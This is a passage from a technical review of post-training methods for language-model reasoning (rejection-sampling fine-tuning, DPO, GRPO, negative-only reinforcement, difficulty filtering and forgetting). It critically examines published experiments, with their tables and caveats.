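Setlur and colleagues cut each wrong solution off after the first step with the lowest chance of recovery and paired the fragment with a correct solution. DPO on these pairs matched the effect of using eight times as many synthetic problems, while RFT matched the effect of using twice as many. The gain in accuracy is less dramatic, because in their fitted curves the error rate falls with the number of problems $D$ as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. Eight times the data would therefore cut errors by about 27% and 10%, respectively.

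The method also needs far more sampling than RFT, because it generates continuations from every step of eight wrong solutions per problem. The verifier checks each continuation, which provides extra feedback, so the comparison with RFT doesn't isolate the value of failures. The comparison with ordinary DPO is more informative because both methods trained on wrong solutions, but only the one that located the bad step improved the model.

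Setlur and colleagues prove that a version of their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage. The proof requires the two solutions in a pair to branch from the same partial solution, but most of their experiments used pairs that did not.

Later work has continued to look for failed samples that are more useful for training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

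### Training on successes alone or failures alone

With rewards of 1 and −1, the REINFORCE update is the sum of a part that makes successful samples more likely and a part that makes failed samples less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on each part separately. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 8 fresh rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts per batch. Both versions used PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so the successes-only version is nearly the same as RAFT++.

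The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, based on 256 answers per test problem. Weighted REINFORCE, a third version, uses both parts but multiplies the updates from successes by 0.1.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
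| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, slightly more than training on successes alone, and kept pass@256 at the base model's level. The model trained on successes alone left 8.8% of MATH problems unsolved after 256 attempts, compared with 3.1% for the base model. Even with four attempts, it solved only 81.6% of the problems, while the base model solved 83.7%. The policy's entropy fell quickly when training used only successes, as it did under RAFT++, but stayed close to the base model's when training used only failures.

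The differences on the two smaller tests amount to a few problems. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the base model solved 14 within 256 attempts and the failures-only model solved 16. The MATH results are stronger evidence for the loss of variety.

The contrast was sharper with a second model, Qwen3-4B. This model has a thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before it answers, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Training on failures alone raised its score on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% that the untrained model reaches in thinking mode. Training on successes alone brought no improvement, even though the model clearly had the ability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewarding successes strengthens whichever way of answering is already dominant.

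### Why the two halves behave differently

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the raw scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. Suppose tokens A and B both lead to correct answers and C leads to a wrong one, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For one sampled token, a REINFORCE step changes the raw scores in these proportions:

| Sampled token | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
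|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B, rewarded | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| C, penalised | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

Rewarding token A lowers the probability of token B, which is also correct, by more than it lowers the probability of token C. Penalising C raises the probabilities of both correct tokens, A and B, in proportion to their current values.

This explanation is incomplete, because on fresh samples the two kinds of update agree on average. Weighting the first two rows by how often the model samples A and B gives +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. Weighting the last row by 0.2 gives the same numbers. The gap in Zhu and colleagues' results must therefore come from something the average leaves out.

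One possible cause is that, with only eight rollouts per prompt, one correct answer appears more often than the others by chance. Training then makes that answer more likely and the others less likely, which widens the gap. Another possible cause is repeated updates on one batch, because clipping limits how much a success can raise a rare token's probability. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The single-part runs also trained on fewer rollouts per batch than PPO and GRPO and had no KL penalty, so the cleanest comparison is between the two single-part runs.

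Failures-only training depends on the model already giving good answers much of the time. When training on a failure lowers a token's probability, that probability moves to other tokens that were already likely, which helps only if those alternatives are often right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of MATH problems before training. The starting models did not have comparable accuracy on the task where Samineni and colleagues' failures-only version fell behind.

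Zhu and colleagues also saw a noticeable decline after hundreds of updates on failures alone, but not with weighted REINFORCE. For rewards of 1 and 0, weighted REINFORCE is equivalent to using a baseline of about 0.91, while training on failures alone is equivalent to using a baseline of 1. A few positive updates therefore seem enough to stabilise training without losing much variety, at least in the Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

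### Whether reinforcement learning solves new problems

The drop in pass@k is central to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If training had added abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot, even with many attempts.

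Running exactly $k$ attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Yue and colleagues therefore drew $n \ge k$ rollouts, counted the $c$ correct ones and averaged the following quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ rollouts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong.

The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved only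 one that its starting model had missed.

They also followed a GRPO run on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, with 821 similar problems as a test:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

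The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test set by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same 300 steps, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. At 128 prompts per step, it had seen each training problem about 29 times by the end. Much of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training for a long time on a small set of prompts.

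Results for other algorithms also suggest that the length of training matters. Yue and colleagues compared six policy-gradient algorithms, including GRPO at its 150-step stage. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). On the olympiad-style test problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that base models consistently perform better at large $k$.

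Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Drawing 32 rollouts per prompt during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly.

### Objections to pass@k

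Lucky guesses are the most obvious problem with pass@k in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found one for 5 of 6, with one ambiguous case left out. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the check covers few of the hardest problems. Guessing is less of a concern for the programming results because a random guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests.

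Another objection is that pass@k can hide large improvements when k is large. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% has a pass@1,024 of 99.4%, so raising its pass rate to 50% barely changes the score. A user who gets one answer would notice the improvement, and a user with 1,024 rollouts but no verifier could not pick out a correct one. Yue and colleagues accept this and use pass@k to measure a model's limits, not its practical value. But even random text would contain a correct solution given enough attempts, so the limit depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

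Their more direct evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already available to the base model comes from perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. The base model gave the trained model's solutions perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so it could readily have produced them. This test covered only two AIME problems with 16 solutions each, which is too few to show that training never produces new reasoning.

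Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems its base model can't. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the base model solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the model trained with GRPO solved 15 and the one trained with weighted REINFORCE solved 17. Differences this small could be chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that models can go beyond the base model if reinforcement learning follows a curriculum, a planned order of training problems. A curriculum might work by giving the model problems it sometimes solves, so that each stage prepares it to learn from the next.

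Training on solutions from a stronger model can raise pass@k. A model that DeepSeek trained on solutions from its stronger R1 model had a higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues tested. RFT on a model's own samples has no such outside source, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it is more likely than GRPO to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, even when the samples are fresh.

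### Fresh samples and earlier skills

Training on a new task can also damage unrelated skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because a model that learns less may also forget less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared GRPO and SFT at their best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks, even without a KL penalty. SFT on solutions from outside the model reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially after training on mathematics.

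GRPO differs from SFT in both its use of failures and the source of its samples. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Source of samples | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| The current model, throughout training | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed data from outside the model | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO: more forgetting |

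Training on failed samples made little difference to forgetting. Sampling from the current model and training only on its correct answers, which amounts to RFT with constant resampling, protected earlier skills about as well as GRPO did. Shenfeld and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues, in a paper from the same year, instead attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its use of failed samples. The four-way comparison is evidence against that explanation, although it covers one task and one small model.

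Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved from the original model on the new task, measured as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original. In a small image-classification experiment, this KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method produced the model. The size of the parameter change accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

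The image experiment also shows that SFT doesn't have to cause forgetting. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit with the same parity counted as a correct answer. This let Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting, so the training data mattered more than the algorithm.

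In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used correct rollouts from a model trained by reinforcement learning for SFT on a box-pushing puzzle and an arithmetic card game. When the training prompts contained varied instructions, SFT matched or beat their reinforcement-learning baselines on changed rules and harder puzzles. They did not measure forgetting, and their data still depended on an earlier run of reinforcement learning.

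### Whether iterated RFT has the same protection

In the four-way comparison, the fixed data differs from the current model's samples in both age and source. One-round RFT falls between them because its data is fixed but comes from the model itself.

In theory, RFT should stay close to the original model even without fresh samples. Let $p$ be the original model's pass rate on a prompt and $q^*$ the distribution of its correct rollouts. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct outputs,

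$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + \log(1/p)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $q = q^*$, so the filtered distribution is the closest fully correct one to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove the same fact and use it to explain why reinforcement learning changes the model so little. The same reasoning applies equally to one round of RFT, whose training data comes from exactly this distribution. Later rounds would ideally keep the same target.

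The argument has two weak points. First, the formula uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though in the image experiment both directions predicted it almost equally well. Second, memorising particular rollouts can move the model away from $q^*$. Resampling limits this because each new batch comes from the current model.

Iterated RFT should therefore forget less than SFT on outside solutions, and probably less than one-round RFT that trains on the same rollouts many times. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods like iterated RFT, which keep sampling but train on slightly old data. Chaudhry's iterated version closed part of the accuracy gap with GRPO, but accuracy on a new task doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten. A direct test would train one-round RFT, iterated RFT and GRPO to the same accuracy on a new task, then compare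 their scores on old tasks.

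## Experiments that change the filter or the prompts

Most of the experiments so far changed both the training method and the data. Changing only the data measures the contribution of filtering more directly. Even then, a filter that keeps only correct rollouts removes wrong answers, shifts the training set towards easy prompts and makes the set smaller, all at the same time.

Suppose a model solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and a team draws 100 rollouts for each. Four training sets would separate the effects:

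| Training set | Rollouts from the easy prompt | Rollouts from the hard prompt | Wrong answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A random half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random rollouts in the filter's proportions | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| Correct rollouts only | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The first two sets differ in amount, the second and third in difficulty mix, and the last two in whether they contain wrong answers. The separation isn't perfect, because the shift towards easy prompts by itself removes 32 of the 50 wrong answers. Published studies rarely include the two middle sets. The filter's effects on amount and difficulty can be large. In Chaudhry's experiment, it discarded 59% of the rollouts for the mixed prompts and skewed the rest towards easy ones.

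### Removing wrong answers and bad steps

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) trains models on long software tasks and compares fine-tuning with and without a filter. The tasks come from chains of up to five related pull requests (proposed code changes) in nine public repositories. GLM-4.6, an open-weight language model, works through each chain, building each patch on its earlier ones. GLM-4.6 also judges each patch by comparing it with the human developers' version and scoring it from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.8, GLM-4.6 gives written feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds. The pipeline discards trajectories (records of the model's reasoning and tool use) that still score below 0.8.

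The ablation fine-tunes GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories. The paper lists 1,181 queries for both fine-tuned versions.

| Benchmark | Untrained GLM-4.6 | Fine-tuned without the filter | Fine-tuned with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing software issues) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data-science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
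| τ²-bench (simulated retail customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

In this experiment, the filter mostly prevented fine-tuning from harming the model. The filtered version scored twice as high as the unfiltered one, but only 0.016 higher than the model with no fine-tuning. That gain came from SciCode, where the scores fit an increase from 4 to 11 solved problems out of 65. The average on the other four benchmarks fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

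Wrong answers alone do not easily explain the size of the damage. A model that imitates a fresh, unfiltered sample of its own outputs should not change on average, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]$ is zero. With the listed batch size of 64, two passes over 1,181 trajectories would also give only about 37 updates, at a low learning rate. Random noise in so few updates seems unlikely to cut a SWE-bench score from 0.608 to 0.090. A systematic fault in the raw trajectories is more plausible, such as many runs that GLM-4.6 never finished properly. If so, a much cruder filter might have prevented most of the loss.

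The comparison also mixes filtering with revision. Trajectories that passed may include corrections made after the judge's feedback, and *daVinci-Agency* doesn't state whether the unfiltered ones do. The judge didn't test the patches, so some accepted trajectories probably contain faulty code.

A successful trajectory can still contain steps that are not worth imitating. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. A program checked only the final state of the computer, so an agent could pass after many useless clicks. A judge model therefore masked redundant steps in each successful trajectory so that the agent didn't train on them. For impossible tasks, the team kept only the reasoning and the final decision to stop and report failure.

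Xue and colleagues say that without aggressive filtering of steps, agents became fragile and could click the same spot endlessly. They don't report scores with and without the masking, and their ablation covers only whole training stages. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, RFT added 3.1 percentage points to a 32-billion-parameter model, and DPO on pairs built around the agent's mistakes then added 3.2. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.7 and 3.0 points. The RFT gains reflect the combined effect of the masking, the choice of tasks and the extra training, so they are at most indirect evidence that the masking works.

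### Easy, medium and hard prompts

With GRPO, researchers can study the choice of prompts without stored answers. In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 or 500 problems. Programs generated the problems, which involve counting, graphs or positions on a grid. The team graded each problem's difficulty by how many of ten other language models solved it, and called it easy if more than two thirds did. A mixed set contained equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems.

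Mixed sets were up to five times as sample-efficient as easy ones. Given the sizes tested, this means that 100 mixed problems did about as well as 500 easy ones. The design could not have measured a factor larger than five. The other comparisons showed smaller benefits.

Easy problems give GRPO fewer groups with mixed outcomes, which explains part of the advantage. At a pass rate of 95%, only about 34% of groups of eight are mixed, compared with 99% at a pass rate of 50%. A group of all-correct answers can still give a signal about style, because Bauer and colleagues added small rewards for a clear answer format and penalties for too many steps.

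The sets differed in more than difficulty, as Bauer and colleagues acknowledge. Harder graph problems, for instance, have more nodes and involve different operations, so a mixed set is also more varied. It also resembles the test more closely, because the test problems came from all three difficulty levels. The experiment supports training on a range of problems like those the model will face, but it can't show that difficulty itself caused the gain.

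Chaudhry repeated the comparison on the counting task and added RFT. With 100 prompts in each set, RFT scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the mixed set than on the easy set, which met the pre-registered criterion. The mixed set gave RFT only 7,961 correct rollouts, compared with 13,834 from the easy set, so more data can't explain the gain. GRPO gained 4.4 points, but its runs varied so much that this did not meet the criterion. Removing the prompts that the base model always or never solved in eight attempts did not help RFT.

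The best mix may also change during training. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that medium-difficulty problems gave the fastest early progress for a 7-billion-parameter model, while adding some harder ones raised its final accuracy. This may be because problems that are too hard at first become useful as the model improves.

### Difficulty when every answer is correct

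Filtering by difficulty has a different effect when the training answers don't come from the model. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. They argue that reinforcement learning generalises well because it learns mainly from medium-difficulty examples, and that SFT could gain the same benefit from filtering by difficulty.

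They sampled eight answers for each training example and labelled the example easy if all eight were right, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They ran SFT separately on each group, using the same number of examples and 100 training steps for each. The training targets were the dataset's own labels, such as the name of the object in a picture, rather than the sampled answers. The filter therefore changed which examples were used for training but did not select among the model's answers.

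The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on photographs from ImageNet. The last two columns show its accuracy on different kinds of image: artistic renditions such as drawings, and photographs that image classifiers often misclassify.

| Training examples | ImageNet photographs | Artistic renditions | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three groups | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
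| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on medium or hard examples improved performance on the original task equally, but training on hard examples lowered the larger model's score on artistic renditions by 14 points and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 9. The pattern was much weaker on a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes. Training the larger model on hard examples changed its scores on unfamiliar data for that task by no more than a point in either direction.

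Lu and colleagues then trained on medium examples alone, or on easy and medium ones, and report better results than GRPO on unfamiliar data, with less computation. GRPO used the full training set but learned little from the easy and hard examples, so the result suggests that choosing examples well can make up for using a simpler algorithm on these tasks.

That doesn't transfer directly to RFT. With eight samples per prompt, RFT already trains only on what Lu and colleagues call easy and medium prompts, because a prompt the model fails all eight times produces no training examples. The harm they measured comes from pushing the model towards an answer it would almost never give. Fitting a label the model gives a 1% probability requires a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ on that example, compared with 0.69 for a label at 50%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that larger divergences go with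 more forgetting. A rare correct rollout is less risky because the model wrote the reasoning itself, although the divergence for that prompt can still be large.

The hard group may also contain mislabelled examples. If a photograph has the wrong label, a good model will disagree with the label every time, and the example will count as hard. Removing hard examples could then help partly because it removes wrong answers. Lu and colleagues used groups of equal size, which rules out the amount of data as an explanation, but not label errors.

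A similar filter gave a smaller gain in robotics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMind*, dropped examples that an 8-billion-parameter model never got right in several attempts and limited the number that it always got right. The fine-tuned model averaged 68.7% over 18 benchmarks, compared with 66.6% for one trained on randomly chosen data. The largest gain was 4.3 points, on general image understanding, while planning improved by 0.4 points. For data that a language model had to score, filtering took 85% of this training stage's time.

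### Drawing more samples for hard prompts

A team can spend more of its sampling on hard prompts instead of discarding them. *DART-Math* (2024) did this for RFT in mathematics, to correct the skew towards easy questions. Across four base models, models trained on its data beat those trained on ordinary rejection-sampled data on most benchmarks. Scores on GSM8K improved little, which *DART-Math* attributes to the benchmark's easy questions, since ordinary sampling already finds correct answers to most of them and leaves little skew to correct.

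EvoCUA uses an adaptive version with a series of sampling budgets, each with a required success rate that falls as the budget grows. Each task gets the smallest budget at which the agent meets the requirement. For example, with budgets of 4, 16 and 64 attempts and required rates of 75%, 25% and 5%, a task that the agent solves 3 times out of 4 stops at 4 attempts, while a task that it solves 1 time in 10 goes on to 64. The harder task would supply more than six successes on average from 64 attempts, compared with fewer than two under a fixed budget of 16. Xue and colleagues do not report a comparison run with a uniform budget, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

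EmbodiedMind applies the idea to reinforcement learning and compares it with an alternative. Its training data covers many kinds of task, and some produce far fewer mixed-outcome prompts than others. The method tracks the share $\eta$ of useful prompts for each kind and draws

$$\frac{K}{N\eta}$$

prompts from it, where $K$ is the total number of useful prompts wanted and $N$ is the number of kinds. With $K = 800$ and ten kinds, a kind with 80% useful prompts needs 100 draws, and one with 20% needs 400. When fresh prompts run out, the method returns to hard ones from earlier rounds.

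Using quotas to balance the kinds of task, together with reusing hard prompts, raised the average from the fine-tuned model's 68.7% to 69.9%. DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards prompts with uniform results but doesn't balance the kinds of task, lowered it to 68.0%. Almost all of the difference came from measuring distances and sizes in three dimensions, where the balanced run scored 78.9% and DAPO scored 69.5%. DAPO did slightly better on planning and on general image understanding. Balancing therefore seems to have protected one skill that DAPO damaged, rather than improving every skill. Because the balanced run also reused hard prompts, its gains can't be attributed to the quotas alone.

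### The amount of data

More filtered data usually helps, but few experiments change the amount alone. Xue and colleagues ran three rounds of RFT on an early version of their 72-billion-parameter agent:

| Round | Training samples | Gain over the starting model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 226,000 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 8.1 |

Each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points between the first two rounds and 0.6 between the last two. But the second round started from the model that the first had produced, while the third went back to the starting model and pooled the data from all three, so the source of the samples changed along with their number. Xue and colleagues think that noise and outdated samples limited the later gains. If so, better filtering matters more as a dataset grows. Training on random subsets of the final million samples would isolate the effect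 of the amount of data.

In *daVinci-Agency*, larger training sets gave worse results. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.441 over six benchmark scores before training and 0.475 after training on 239 examples built from chains of related pull requests. Training on 2,786 examples that each covered a single pull request lowered the average to 0.315, and training on a public set of 66,000 Claude 3.7 Sonnet trajectories lowered it to 0.373. These sets differ in much more than size. The 239 examples average 85,000 tokens each, or about 20 million in total, so the number of examples understates how much text the small set contains. Still, the results show that fine-tuning a strong model on a large training set of the wrong kind can leave it worse than no fine-tuning.

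Bauer and colleagues cite two similar findings for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues trained on 1,400 selected mathematics problems and matched the results of training on 8,500. Tan and colleagues found that reusing problems up to 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones. Reusing problems probably works less well for RFT on a stored dataset, which repeats the answers too.

### Filtering before GRPO

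Many teams fine-tune a model before running GRPO, so the filter that gives the best fine-tuned model may not give the best model after GRPO. Xue and colleagues noticed that heavy initial fine-tuning often produced good scores but left the model harder to improve later. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter designed around this problem.

TailSFT filters out sequences that the model has already learned well. It records the model's loss on every sequence before training, then skips the sequences in each batch whose loss has fallen the most since the start. For example, it would skip a sequence whose loss fell from 1.2 to 0.5 before skipping one whose loss fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The answers come from public instruction sets for mathematics and programming, not from the model in training, and TailSFT doesn't check whether they are correct.

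The aim is to keep the model able to produce many different answers. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of sequences the model can already produce, which lowers the probability of other useful answers. Higher pass@k matters for GRPO because each group needs at least one success.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the open model OLMo-3 7B and compared 18 combinations of training data and test. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of them, while its effect on pass@1 was mixed. They then ran GRPO from both the ordinary SFT and TailSFT models, with identical settings and four rollouts per prompt. Each cell below lists the figure for ordinary SFT first and TailSFT second.

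| Fine-tuning data and test | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH-500 problems | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
| Self-OSS-Instruct, MBPP+ | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
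| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

In all three programming comparisons, the TailSFT model was worse on single attempts (pass@1) before GRPO and better afterwards. A team that chose its starting model by pass@1 would have picked the wrong one each time. Ordinary SFT with fewer steps would be another useful control, because it also leaves the model closer to its starting point and might preserve some of the same variety.

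RFT's usual filter does almost the opposite, keeping answers that the model can already produce, mostly to questions it often gets right. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, training on successes alone lowered pass@256. A round of RFT before GRPO could therefore raise accuracy at first but leave GRPO with less to learn from. Malladi and colleagues did not test self-generated data, so it is unclear whether skipping well-learned sequences would prevent this in RFT.

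## Experiments that change only the policy-optimisation algorithm

Replacing one working policy-optimisation algorithm with another usually changes a model's score by a few percentage points. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, for instance, scores for REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO were within 4.2 points of each other on both models. Gaps tend to be larger when one algorithm trains badly at the chosen settings, or when the comparison also changes the training data.

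Early comparisons covered few algorithms. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) tried to separate the effects of data, training procedure and loss function, but it covered only two or three algorithms, according to Li (2026). Li's own study, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared far more.

### Eight algorithms at up to four model sizes

Li wrote a common codebase, OXRL, for about 240 training runs, so that the optimiser and most other settings stayed the same while the loss changed. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the training problems came from GSM8K.

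SFT trained the model to imitate the dataset's reference solutions. Four preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) trained it on pairs of responses it had generated itself. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Three versions of GRPO sampled new rollouts during training. SGRPO computes a probability ratio for each token, GSPO computes one for the whole rollout, and CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight.

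The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model solved.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
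| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored highest, 3.6 points above SFT, but took about twelve times as many GPU-hours. Among the methods that don't sample during training, SFT ranked first and SimPO last at 1.5 billion, and they swapped places at 7 billion. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA but updated all the weights of the smaller ones. Repeating three of the 3B runs with LoRA changed their scores by less than 2 points, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

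The reversal is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts an answer only if it has the expected format. A more flexible rule extracts a number from the text whatever the format, although it can pick the wrong one. Under the flexible rule, DPO leads at 7B with 85.0%, SimPO drops to fourth with 81.0%, and the spread among the five methods falls from 9.4 points to 4.7. Part of the reversal remains, because DPO still beats SFT at 7B, which it did not do at 1.5B.

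Format matters even more at 3B, where the strict scores alone would suggest that training had helped. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score by about 7 points but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO lowered the flexible score to 42.9%.

The differences at 1.5B nearly vanished on other tests. Scores for SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. On an average of three general reasoning tests, the range was 0.47 points with IPO included. MATH has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on that test means little. The models had trained only on GSM8K, so the other tests measured how well that training transferred. Training on MATH itself might have separated the algorithms more.

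### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained 1.5B models with 20 versions of the DPO loss, with five runs each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and no other version was significantly better. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Testing 19 alternatives makes a false positive more likely, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the p-value threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0026.

This is weak evidence that the losses are equally good. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss, averaged 53.9%. It led DPO by 4.1 points, but the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.013 before correction). A test that can miss a 4-point difference cannot rule out gains of 2 or 3 points. This result also seems inconsistent with Li's statement that five runs are enough to detect a 1-point difference. Li used each version's published default settings, and tuning might have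 changed the order.

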